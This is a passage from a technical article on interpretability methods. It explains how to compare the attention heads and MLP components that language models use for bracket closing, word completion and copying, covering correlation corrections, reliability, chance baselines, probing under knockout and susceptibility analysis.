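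This works well if a few components dominate, as in the invented example, but less well if the general factor is spread thinly over many components or if a component has both a general and a specific role.

#### Comparing within layers and component types

Bansal and colleagues found that the important heads were mostly in the middle layers, both on average and for individual tasks. That pattern alone would produce a positive correlation between two tasks' profiles. Suppose differences between layers account for half the variance in each profile, and the layer averages are the same for both tasks. The profiles will correlate at 0.5 even if the scores of heads within each layer are unrelated across the two tasks.

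Subtracting each layer's average from the scores of its heads removes this effect. MLP blocks need separate treatment because each layer has only one, and its score may be much larger than those of single heads. But if two tasks really do share a circuit concentrated in one layer, subtracting the layer average also removes part of the evidence for it.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) applies the same idea to sets of heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, two experimental settings shared 85 of their top 100 heads. The researchers split several such pairs of top-head lists into shared heads and heads specific to one setting. They then compared how necessary each set was with how necessary 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers were.

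None of the 12 setting-specific sets was detectably more necessary than its random controls. The apparent difference between shared and specific heads could have come from the size of the sets, since the specific sets contained 9 to 65 heads and the shared ones 35 to 91. For half of the pairs, the researchers also tested random subsets of the shared heads that were the same size as the specific sets, and these had no detectable effect either.

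#### Subtracting an average profile

Another approach is to measure profiles for many unrelated tasks and subtract their average. This removes the general factor if every task depends on it equally. With only a few tasks, though, the subtraction itself creates a correlation between the resulting profiles.

Suppose that $K$ tasks have unrelated specific parts of equal spread, and that the average covers all $K$ of them. After the subtraction, the expected correlation between any two tasks is

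$$r = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

This happens because the remaining scores for each component must add up to zero across tasks, so if one is positive, the others are negative on average. With two tasks, the correlation is exactly −1. For example, head A's scores of 0.5 and 0 become +0.25 and −0.25. With three tasks the expected correlation is −0.5, and with 15 it is −0.07. A researcher who subtracts the average across punctuation, word completion and copying will probably find negative correlations between the three tasks, whatever the model does.

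Leaving the two tasks of interest out of the average reverses the sign of the error. If the average covers $K$ other tasks, subtracting it leaves the same remainder from those tasks in both corrected profiles. Unrelated tasks then have an expected correlation of $+1/(K+1)$, which is 0.25 for three reference tasks and about 0.05 for twenty. Twenty varied tasks would be a reasonable minimum, and they shouldn't include several that depend on copying.

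#### Partial correlation

Subtraction leaves some of the general factor behind if one task depends on it more than the other. Partial correlation allows for this by fitting a separate multiple of $g$ to each profile and correlating what remains. If $r_{xy}$ is the raw correlation between the tasks and $r_{xg}$ and $r_{yg}$ are their correlations with the general factor, then

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

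If the raw correlation is 0.60 and both tasks correlate with the general factor at 0.8, the partial correlation is −0.11. If they correlate with it at 0.7, the partial correlation is +0.22. A small change in the estimate of $g$ can therefore determine whether two tasks appear slightly related or slightly opposed.

Controlling for a noisy estimate of $g$ also removes too little of the correlation that comes from the general factor. Suppose two tasks correlate at 0.64 only because each correlates with the true general factor at 0.8. Their partial correlation should be zero, but if half the variance in the estimate of $g$ is noise, it is still 0.47. Averaging over more reference tasks and prompts reduces this error. Using the first principal component of many tasks' profiles also reduces it if some of those tasks depend on the general factor more than others.

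### Noise and reliability

The reliability of a profile is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between components. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of two profiles and their errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

With both reliabilities at 0.5, identical circuits will have an observed correlation of 0.5.

A researcher can easily estimate the reliability of the punctuation profile by randomly splitting the prompts in half, computing a profile from each half, and correlating the two. If the halves correlate at $r_h$, the reliability of the profile from all the prompts is about $2r_h/(1+r_h)$, so a correlation of 0.6 implies a reliability of 0.75. She then does the same for copying. If the copying profile's reliability is 0.60, the highest correlation she can expect between the two tasks' profiles is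 $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.60}$, or 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then mean that the profiles are nearly as similar as the measurements could show.

She should compute the reliability after removing the general factor, because a few huge scores can make a noisy profile look reliable. In the invented example, if each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the punctuation profile has a reliability of 0.96 with MLP0 and 0.33 without it. Using 0.96 to set the upper limit on the correlation across the heads would lead her to mistake noise for evidence of separate circuits.

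The formula also assumes that the errors for the two tasks are unrelated. If punctuation and copying prompts come from the same passages, one odd passage can distort both profiles in the same way and raise their correlation. Using separate passages for the two tasks avoids this.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much importance scores vary from prompt to prompt. With exact interventions in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. With gradient estimates from EAP, it often exceeded the mean.

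That is less of a problem for a profile, which averages over prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is 5% of the mean. The problem is greater when a researcher turns scores into a circuit, because a small error can move an edge across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues ran the discovery method on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Two circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and acknowledge that a core of the circuit might be stable even though other edges change.

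The result makes a cross-task overlap hard to interpret on its own. Li and Subramani found a cross-task overlap of 0.56 with EAP-IG, in other models and for neurons rather than edges. Their tasks could be as similar as two runs on the same task, or the tasks could differ a great deal and the method could be more stable in those models. Measuring same-task overlap with the same model and method would show which explanation is right.

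A better scoring method can reduce the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose CEAP, a modified version of EAP-IG. CEAP multiplies the slope at each step between the two prompts by the change in a component's activation during that step, while EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change. If an activation changes mostly in the last step, CEAP gives the slope there most of the weight. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

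More prompts and better scores won't help if the task mixes prompts that use different circuits. Wu and colleagues also found circuits for single prompts about subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. In GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. If punctuation prompts behave like this, a random split will put both kinds of template in each half, and reliability will be high despite the difference.

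Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording, with an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits for paraphrased prompts. But they averaged scores over whole datasets and didn't paraphrase the agreement task, so the two results don't directly conflict. The safest course is to split the punctuation data by template as well as at random. If two punctuation templates differ as much as punctuation and copying do, the difference between the tasks isn't evidence that each task has its own circuit.

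Wu and colleagues found a similar need for comparison in models trained to have few nonzero weights. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates of one task overlapped more, but the overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount. The increase within a task therefore doesn't by itself show progress towards a single circuit per task.

### How much overlap would occur by chance?

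Two random sets of $k$ components from a model with $N$ components share $k^2/N$ components on average. For circuits of 14 components in a model with 144, that is 1.36. Hanna and colleagues test overlaps against the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each number of shared components for two random sets. Two random sets of 14 share four or more components about 3% of the time and five or more about 0.5%.

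Two circuits can easily overlap more than that baseline, and may do so only because both include the general factor. If two circuits of 14 components each contain the nine components of the first layer plus five others chosen at random, they will share 9.2 components on average, for an overlap of about 0.49. Being at similar depths also raises the overlap. If both circuits lie in the same four layers of Pythia-1B, with their components spread evenly and chosen at random within each layer, they will share 5.4 on average. A fair baseline uses random sets that match the real circuits in the number of components from each layer and of each type.

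Correlations also need a baseline, which a researcher can get by shuffling the components. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports both a baseline and a measure of reliability, though for profiles of attention rather than importance. A single document's profile had a correlation of 0.95 with the average profile of 169 others, while shuffling the heads gave an average correlation of 0.000 between models. Since the average of 169 documents contains little noise, the reliability of one document's profile must be roughly $0.95^2$, or about 0.9. Importance profiles come from interventions and may be much noisier, but the same two checks would apply to them.

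Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, compared head rankings with chance in four models that process video. Each model has 384 attention heads. Removing one head often has little effect, so they knocked out a random quarter of the heads at a time, 3,000 times, and scored each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials where it was knocked out. This gives redundant heads some credit, since a head's backup is also missing in about a quarter of those trials. They ranked the heads separately for recognizing actions and recognizing objects.

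| Model | Spearman correlation between rankings | Heads in both top quarters (24 expected by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.61 | 57 |
| VideoMAE | 0.43 | 46 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.43 | 51 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 0.17 | 34 |

All four overlaps exceed chance. The smallest, 34 heads, is 2.7 standard deviations above the 24 that random sets would share on average. The differences between models are harder to interpret, because VideoMAE V2 may use more specialized heads or its rankings may be noisier. If both of its rankings had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.57 would be measured as 0.17. The overlaps also don't show whether the shared heads are specific to these two tasks or part of a general factor in video recognition.

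Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) use chance as a different kind of reference point in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They studied how models do a task from examples in the prompt, and scored heads on two functions, identifying the set of possible labels and favouring the correct label over the others. They compared the top 3% of heads for each function with the top 3% of induction heads. Two random sets of that size would have an expected overlap of 0.015.

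In Llama 3 8B, induction heads overlapped with label-identifying heads far more than chance would predict, and more than they did with the heads that choose the correct label. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for identifying labels. They ranked at about 50% for choosing the correct label, as randomly chosen heads would. Label-identifying heads were also more consistent across 21 pairs of datasets than the heads that choose the correct label.

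These scores are calculated from the heads' outputs and attention, not from knockouts. Part of the difference in consistency may come from the formulas, because output size could act as a general factor in one ranking but not the other. The label-identifying score is the length of the part of a head's output that points towards the labels, so a head with large outputs will tend to score high on every dataset. The other score divides by that length, which removes the advantage.

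Overlap can also change with the threshold for counting a head as part of a circuit. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, ran a randomized search for important heads in Gemma-9B 20 times on each of three tasks: judging grammar, checking equations and checking word problems. Among heads selected in at least half the runs, grammar and equations had an overlap of about 20%. Among those selected in at least three quarters, that overlap fell to about 9%, slightly less than the roughly 10% between equations and word problems. At 95%, the tasks overlapped very little. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that tasks share weaker heads but not their strongest ones.

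The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The reversal at the middle threshold depends on a difference of about one percentage point in one model. The threshold also measures how consistently the search selects a head, which isn't the same as how much the task depends on it. When a head has a good substitute, the search may select that head in only some runs.

A strict threshold can make identical circuits look separate. Suppose two tasks use the same heads, and each run of the search finds each head with a probability of 0.9. A head will pass the 95% threshold, which requires at least 19 of 20 runs, only 39% of the time. It will pass on both tasks 15% of the time and on at least one task 63% of the time, so the expected overlap is about 0.24.

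## What does a probe's accuracy under knockout add?

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. It can help show which stage of a task a knockout disrupts, which an importance score can't. For example, knocking out either head of the induction pair ruins copying, so both heads may have the same importance score. If the lower head, which records the previous token, is knocked out, probes should have trouble reading both that record and the token to be copied. The record should still be readable if the induction head is knocked out instead.

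Probing under knockout can also help explain a head that scores high on two tasks. If knocking out the head stops a probe from recovering which brackets are open, but a probe can still recover the token to be copied, the head probably acts at different stages of the two tasks.

### Choosing a variable and training the probe

Each task needs a variable for the probe to read. For brackets, the type of the innermost open bracket is a better variable than the more obvious choice, the number of open brackets. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that this number is just the count of opening brackets minus the count of closing ones. A probe can read it from any representation that contains those counts. The number also doesn't determine the answer, since `( [` and `[ (` both have two open brackets but need different closers.

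For word completion, the variable could be whether the current word is unfinished. The prompts should include tokens like "sap", which is unfinished in "Homo sap" and finished in "maple sap". Otherwise, the probe can get most answers right from the token alone. For copying, the variable is the token that followed the current token when it appeared earlier.

The researcher runs the intact model, records the residual stream at one layer and position, and trains a logistic regression to predict the variable from that vector. She then tests the regression on other prompts. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained probes to identify the language of translated mathematics problems, and put all translations of each problem in the same set, either training or test. Prompts that share a passage or a target word also need to be kept in the same set.

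She then knocks out one or more components upstream of the probe, runs the same prompts again, and measures the accuracy of a frozen probe and a retrained probe. The frozen probe keeps its weights from the intact model, while the retrained probe is trained on the activations after the knockout, with the same split.

Probing is worth repeating at several layers, because a single layer may not show the damage from a knockout. *Start Making Sense(s)* reports that knocking out heads that help interpret ambiguous words in Pythia-410M slightly reduced how well the representations separated word senses on average across layers, but had no systematic effect at the best layer.

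### Reading the results

Let $h$ be the residual stream just after component $c$ has added its output $a_c$. If the knockout replaces that output with a constant $b$, the new vector is

$$h' = h - a_c + b$$

The constant contains no information about the prompt, so the knockout can remove only what $c$ contributed. If other components have written the same information, a retrained probe can still decode it.

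When the frozen probe's accuracy falls but the retrained probe's holds, the information is still there in a different form, and sometimes the change is trivial. Suppose a probe computes a score of 3 when a bracket is open and 1 when none is, with a cutoff at 2, and one head contributes 2 to that score on every prompt. Zeroing the head changes the scores to 1 and −1, so the frozen probe classifies every prompt as having no open bracket. On a set of prompts half of which have an open bracket, its accuracy falls to 50%. A retrained probe moves the cutoff to 0 and makes no mistakes. Mean knockout over the same prompts would avoid the problem, because the head's average contribution to the score is also 2.

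The information may also exist in two copies. In Jiang's example, the model writes a binary variable $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The frozen probe then fails, but a retrained probe reads the second copy perfectly.

Punglia and colleagues removed ten language-related directions from the residual stream, which is a narrower intervention than knocking out a component. The frozen probe's accuracy fell to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three models and to 94.6% in a fourth, while the retrained probe's stayed above 99.7% in every setting they tested. Removing directions found without language labels also substantially lowered the frozen probe's accuracy in those three models. A fall in a frozen probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the information is gone, or even that the intervention targeted that information.

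Often both probes lose some accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that when a model was trained further on a coding reward, a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at each stage fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The paper warns against using these figures to attribute about half of the frozen probe's loss to lost information and the rest to a change of format.

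If both probes fall to baseline, a linear probe can no longer read the information at that position. The information could survive in a nonlinear form or at another position, and the latter is a serious possibility for brackets. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers in which attention in one layer puts over 98% of its weight on the innermost open bracket. A model that attends this way may not need a record of the bracket's type at the final position until late in the computation.

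Behaviour can also get worse while the probe's accuracy holds. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could complete patterns such as AAABAAA with B. When they zeroed 130 heads that attend to repeated items, the model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a frozen classifier still identified the pattern from the outputs of later heads on every prompt. In such cases, the damage may lie downstream of the probe, in the components that turn the information into a prediction, or the model may never have used the information the probe reads.

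That classifier wasn't sensitive enough, though. It also stayed at 100% after they knocked out 130 other heads from similar layers, which lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points and a graded measure of the pattern information by 0.060. The graded measure compares how the later heads' outputs arrange the patterns in two answer formats. It rose from 0.401 to 0.427 when they removed the repetition heads, which is better evidence that the information survived. When a probe starts at 100%, it's sensible to report its loss or margin as well as its accuracy.

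*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar split between information and readout without using knockout. Probes for a text's authorship worked about as well after post-training as before when applied to the text's own positions, but they transferred less well to the position where the model forms its answer.

The opposite can also happen, where a probe fails but the model still performs the task. Jiang found one case among small models that had to report whether a string contained an odd number of ones so far. In one run of Mamba, an architecture without attention, removing 23 directions lowered a retrained probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%), but the model's accuracy didn't fall. The model must have had the information in nonlinear form or obtained it in another way.

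Self-repair is another likely reason a model can still do the task after a component knockout drops the probe's accuracy to baseline. A backup head above the probe's layer may supply the missing information, in which case probe accuracy should recover at a later layer. If it stays at baseline in every later layer, it is more likely that the task doesn't need the variable.

### Why raw drops in accuracy mislead

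Probes for different tasks have different baselines, so it makes little sense to compare raw drops. The share of above-baseline accuracy that a knockout removes is

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{knockout}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Jiang uses this formula with chance as the baseline. Suppose 85% of the positions in a word-completion dataset have finished words. Always answering "finished" would score 0.85, so a fall from 0.93 to 0.89 removes half of the probe's advantage over chance. In a copying dataset, the most common answer might be right only 2% of the time. The same four-point drop, from 0.82 to 0.78, would then remove just 5% of the probe's advantage.

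The 50% share is also much less certain than the 5% share. With separate sets of 1,000 test prompts for the intact and altered models, their standard errors are about 13 and 2 percentage points, respectively. Testing on the same prompts before and after the knockout usually reduces both errors. Balancing the classes helps more, because it lowers the word-completion baseline to 0.50.

Class imbalance can be severe in real code. Jiang labelled Python text with the number of open brackets, and only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks. Ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, differed by as much as 0.55.

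Guessing the most common answer every time is sometimes too weak a baseline. A classifier that sees only the current token might reach 0.89 accuracy on unfinished words. If so, the knockout that lowered the probe's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.89 removed everything the probe gained from context.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The main objection to probes is that a model may not use the information a probe finds in it. The residual stream contains a lot of information about the prompt, and some of it may have no effect on the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that raises this objection, including a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang and a 2022 review of probing by Belinkov. A component knockout doesn't answer the objection. If knocking out a head lowers both the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on the task, the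 head may have written two separate things, one that the probe reads and one that the model uses for the task.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to address the possibility that a probe may score well by memorizing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that the researcher gives each word type a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. For the word-completion probe, "sap" would get a fixed random label wherever it appeared. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence that the model represents the variable. Much higher accuracy on the real labels is better evidence, but the variable could still be useless to the task.

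Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. The researcher removes the probe's directions from the residual stream, lets the model continue, and measures the change in behaviour. According to Tiwari and colleagues' summary, Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it.

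Jiang argues that the common short version of this test, which removes only the probe's direction, doesn't remove the information. In models that had to report bracket depth, removing that direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, yet a retrained probe read the depth as well as before. On the odd-or-even task and a task about permutations, removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which looked like evidence that the models didn't need the information.

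In a longer procedure, the researcher removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or she reaches a limit. She then deletes all those directions in the running model. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, Jiang's models lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even and permutation tasks. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9% of it. The near-zero effects of removing one direction had therefore been badly misleading.

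For bracket depth, the full procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in a 128-dimensional space, where deleting 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by 59%. The comparison is much clearer with 32 directions: deleting the probe's directions reduced performance by 83%, while deleting random ones reduced it by 4%. But in all three tasks, the variable was also the answer the models had to give, so we would expect them to need it. The results are better evidence about how to test whether a model uses a variable than about which variables ordinary language models use.

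Jiang also shows that the layer where a probe works best may not be where the model is most sensitive. In Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to report bracket depth, the probe's accuracy peaked at 98.8% in the last of 12 layers. Removing the probe's direction did the most damage in layer 7, a drop of 30.2 points. Because the test removes only one direction, it shows how fragile each layer's format is, not how much the model needs the information there.

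#### Cases where the two come apart

The small bracket transformers are the closest case to the running examples. A probe read the type of the innermost open bracket with more than 99.99% accuracy, but removing the direction it used had a much smaller effect than blocking attention to that bracket, which lowered accuracy on long-distance brackets by 0.967. Removing directions aligned with a separate distance probe had no effect. Given Jiang's finding, the weak effect of removing a direction doesn't show that the model didn't use the information. The attention result is more informative because it shows a route that the model depends on.

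*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a comparable failure in Minerva-7B. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy, but an intervention based on the probe changed the output in only three cases, no more than a control did. The same caution applies to this result, which comes from a single model.

Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from activations in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that are mostly inactive. They ranked these features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing features from both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with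 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Part of the gap comes from selecting the shared features for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. The result still shows that a probe can depend heavily on features that have little effect on the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the rest of the probe is irrelevant.

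A variable can also have the opposite effect on behaviour from the one a researcher expects. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied an early stage of training at which Pythia-160M tends to complete "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" with "John" instead of "Mary". A probe could read whether a name had appeared before, so they tested whether that signal was causing the mistake. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230. Control directions had almost no effect. With 300 prompts, the first drop could be noise, but the steady decline is less likely to be.

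Information can also matter before a probe can read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In the early layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions altered the model's answer, although probes there read the total count poorly. In the final layers, probes could read the count at those positions, but the positions no longer seemed to pass it on. Similarly, copying fails without the lower head, even though at that head's layer a probe at the final position can't yet read the token to be copied.

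### Comparing what two tasks lose

To compare brackets with copying, a researcher can knock out each task's important components in turn and measure the share of accuracy that both tasks' probes lose. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) did something close to this with sentence representations, but subtracted group averages instead of knocking out components. Subtracting averages that capture syntax hurt a syntax probe much more than subtracting averages that capture meaning. A test that matched sentences to their paraphrases was hurt much more by subtracting the meaning averages, and subtracting the syntax averages improved its results by roughly 5%. Subtracting randomly reassigned averages had little effect on either the probe or the test.

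A split like that would be good evidence that syntax and meaning occupy different directions, but the same components could have written both. For brackets and copying, a split under component knockouts would be stronger evidence that the two tasks use separate components, if the knockouts also damaged behaviour in the same pattern. If both probes lose accuracy under the same knockout, the cause may be a component that every task needs, such as the first layer's MLP block.

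## What is known about punctuation, word completion and copying?

The closest published comparison of the three tasks, by Baker and colleagues, covers one very small transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. They estimated how each head affects the prediction of word parts, word ends, closing brackets and copyable tokens (those that complete a pair already present in the text). The model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, about a tenth of GPT-2's, so it splits many more words. For example, "wavelength" becomes "wa", "vel" and "ength". Predicting the rest of a word is therefore probably a large part of what this model does.

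### Measuring a head's effect without removing it

Instead of knocking heads out, Baker and colleagues made many small random changes to one head's weights, kept the rest of the model fixed, and favoured changes that left the average loss low. For each change they recorded the average loss and the loss on individual tokens. The susceptibility of head $C$ to token $y$ after context $x$ is, in essence,

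$$\chi_C(x,y) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,L(w)-L(w^*),\;\ell_{(x,y)}(w)-L(w)\,\big]$$

where $w^*$ are the trained weights, $w$ the changed ones, $L$ the average loss and $\ell_{(x,y)}$ the loss on this particular token.

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the next token is "sat". If the changes that raise the average loss also tend to make "sat" less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict "sat". If those changes tend to make "sat" more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably lowers the score of "sat" or promotes a different token. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression. They first subtract each head's average over all tokens, so the signs are relative to that average.

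A head can respond to one punctuation mark in opposite ways. Head 1:7 (number 7 in layer 1, counting both from zero) had positive susceptibilities for slashes in web addresses and negative ones for slashes in phrases like "saving/committing". An experimenter who puts every slash into one punctuation task would average the two responses.

### What the sixteen heads have in common

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, patents, legal opinions and emails. For each layer, they made a table with one row per token and one column per head, and ran principal component analysis on it. This method finds the axis along which the rows vary most, then the axis at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

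| Axis | Variance explained, layer 0 | Variance explained, layer 1 | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads, about equally | Word ends, copyable tokens and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Copying | 1.83% | 0.39% | Heads of the copying circuit against the rest | Copyable tokens against word ends |
| Bracket | 0.73% | 0.11% | Five heads, including three known bracket heads | Closing brackets, less clearly |

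The shared axis is so strong that any two heads in a layer respond to tokens in nearly the same way. Because every column has the same variance, the percentages imply an average correlation between heads of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. Baker and colleagues think this axis reflects how the model divides text into words. Word ends, copyable tokens and closing brackets fall on the same side of it and have mostly positive susceptibilities.

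These correlations compare heads across tokens, so they don't show that the three tasks use the same heads. Correlating importance profiles instead compares tasks across heads, and the two calculations can lead to opposite conclusions. In this invented example, each number is a head's average response to one kind of token.

| Kind of token | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ends | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
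| Copyable tokens | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Word starts | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

Any two columns have a correlation above 0.99, but the first two rows have a correlation of −1. An axis that affects every head equally adds the same amount to every entry in a row, and Pearson's correlation removes that amount by subtracting the row's mean. The shared axis differs from a general factor, which would make some components more important than others on every task. Evidence about separate circuits has to come from the variance that the shared axis doesn't explain, which is 4.66% in layer 0 and 0.86% in layer 1.

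### Copying against word endings

The copying axis accounts for 39% of that remainder in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. The heads on one side of it are exactly the five that earlier work had assigned to the model's copying circuit. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are the induction heads, heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend to the previous token, and head 0:5 attends to the current one. Picking three heads from layer 0 and two from layer 1 at random would produce this set about once in 1,600 tries. Baker and colleagues also found the copying circuit on this axis in three more models, which they trained from different random starting points.

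They conclude that the copying circuit expresses copyable tokens while the other heads suppress them, and that the roles are reversed for word endings. The grouping is convincing, but the opposite signs are weaker evidence of suppression than they seem. The copying axis must be at right angles to an axis on which all heads count about equally, so the heads' values on the copying axis must sum to roughly zero. Some heads will therefore have the opposite sign from the copying circuit even if they help with copying, but less than average.

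Other results give the suppression claim some independent support. On patent text, the other six heads in layer 1 had higher susceptibilities for copyable tokens than for tokens in general. Induction head 1:6 did too, but the difference was smaller. The six heads' average susceptibility also increased with context length. This fits suppression, because a longer context contains more pairs that could repeat, but Baker and colleagues say they don't have a full explanation for the increase.

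The evidence for brackets is less clear. Five heads have positive values on the bracket axis, including all three that earlier knockouts had linked to brackets. Five heads chosen at random from the sixteen would include all three about 2% of the time. One of the other two, head 1:4, has no obvious connection to brackets, though it seems to help with two-part verb phrases and the slashes in web addresses. The axis also explains only 0.11% of the variance in layer 1, and other kinds of token contribute to it.

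### Why the measure barely correlates with knockout damage

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities, token by token, with the damage from zeroing a head. They did this for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and mathematics problems and found negligible correlations. They take this as a sign that susceptibility measures something new, but it could also mean that susceptibility has little to do with what the heads contribute.

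The test can't settle this, because the shared axis dominates the susceptibilities. If knockout damage were unrelated to the shared axis but matched the rest of a head's susceptibility perfectly, the correlation would still be only $\sqrt{0.0466} = 0.22$ for a typical head in layer 0 and $\sqrt{0.0086} = 0.09$ in layer 1. A more useful test would remove the shared axis and compare what remains with the knockout damage.

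In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed all sixteen heads of the same model together over the course of training. The shared axis explained 98.81% of the variance at step 900, before the copying circuit had formed, and 95.19% at the end of training, so the heads became somewhat less alike. They also drew a map that places tokens close together if the heads respond to them similarly. Word ends, copyable tokens and brackets tended to occupy different regions, and the layout was similar in all four versions of the model.

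They suggest that each kind of token depends on a different set of heads, though the sets may overlap. That is plausible, but the map would also separate two kinds of token that depend on the same heads in different proportions. If one kind depends twice as much on head A as on head B, and another kind does the opposite, they will appear in different places on the map even though they share both heads.

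The model is tiny, and Baker and colleagues don't expect principal components alone to reveal much in larger models that have learned more complex patterns. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Estimating susceptibilities for all 384 heads cost them about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, for one training checkpoint each.

### Knockouts in the same small model

Researchers had identified the five heads of the copying circuit by where they attend. The labels for the bracket heads come from knockouts by Wang and colleagues (2024), who replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program checked each token for a copying pattern, a bracket pattern or a common token sequence, in that order, and the team inspected the results by hand.

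Besides the five heads of the copying circuit, they found three bracket heads and eight multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps. The program recognized bracket patterns in 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, 43.2% for head 1:3 and 23.4% for head 0:7. Head 1:5 deals with brackets, quotation marks and similar symbols. Head 1:3 mostly deals with paired words such as "neither" and "nor". The tokens most affected by removing head 0:7 resemble those for head 1:5.

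These results depend heavily on how the tasks are defined. Wang and colleagues count "neither … nor" as a bracket pattern, and also "more … th", where "th", the first piece of "than", closes the pair. They class completing the word with "an" as a common sequence, so the two pieces of one word belong to different tasks. If the same comparison has already occurred in the text, the model may produce both pieces by copying.

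Bracket closing in this model also involves more than one process. Wang and colleagues tested sentences with nested and with simple parentheses. Knocking out head 1:5 sharply raised the loss on the closing parentheses. They then disturbed only the information that head 1:5 receives from the multigram heads in layer 0. By the end of training, this substantially impaired the closing of nested parentheses but had little effect on simple ones. The nested case therefore uses extra components, so a bracket profile will depend on how many of the prompts contain nesting.

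The support from layer 0 developed during training. At step 8,500, knocking out head 0:7 mostly affected other common sequences. By the end of training, knocking it out affected many of the same bracket patterns as knocking out head 1:5. Wang and colleagues think the layer 0 heads first learned simple sequences independently and later began passing information to layer 1.

These knockouts show which tokens each head matters to most, but not how much each task depends on each head. Bracket patterns make up 98% of the tokens most harmed by removing head 1:5, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the model's bracket closing depends on that head. Removing a multigram head might also slightly raise the loss on every closing bracket without any bracket appearing among the 1,000 tokens most affected. Since the model has only sixteen heads, a researcher could measure each head's importance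 to all three tasks in 17 runs over the data.

### Brackets in a larger model

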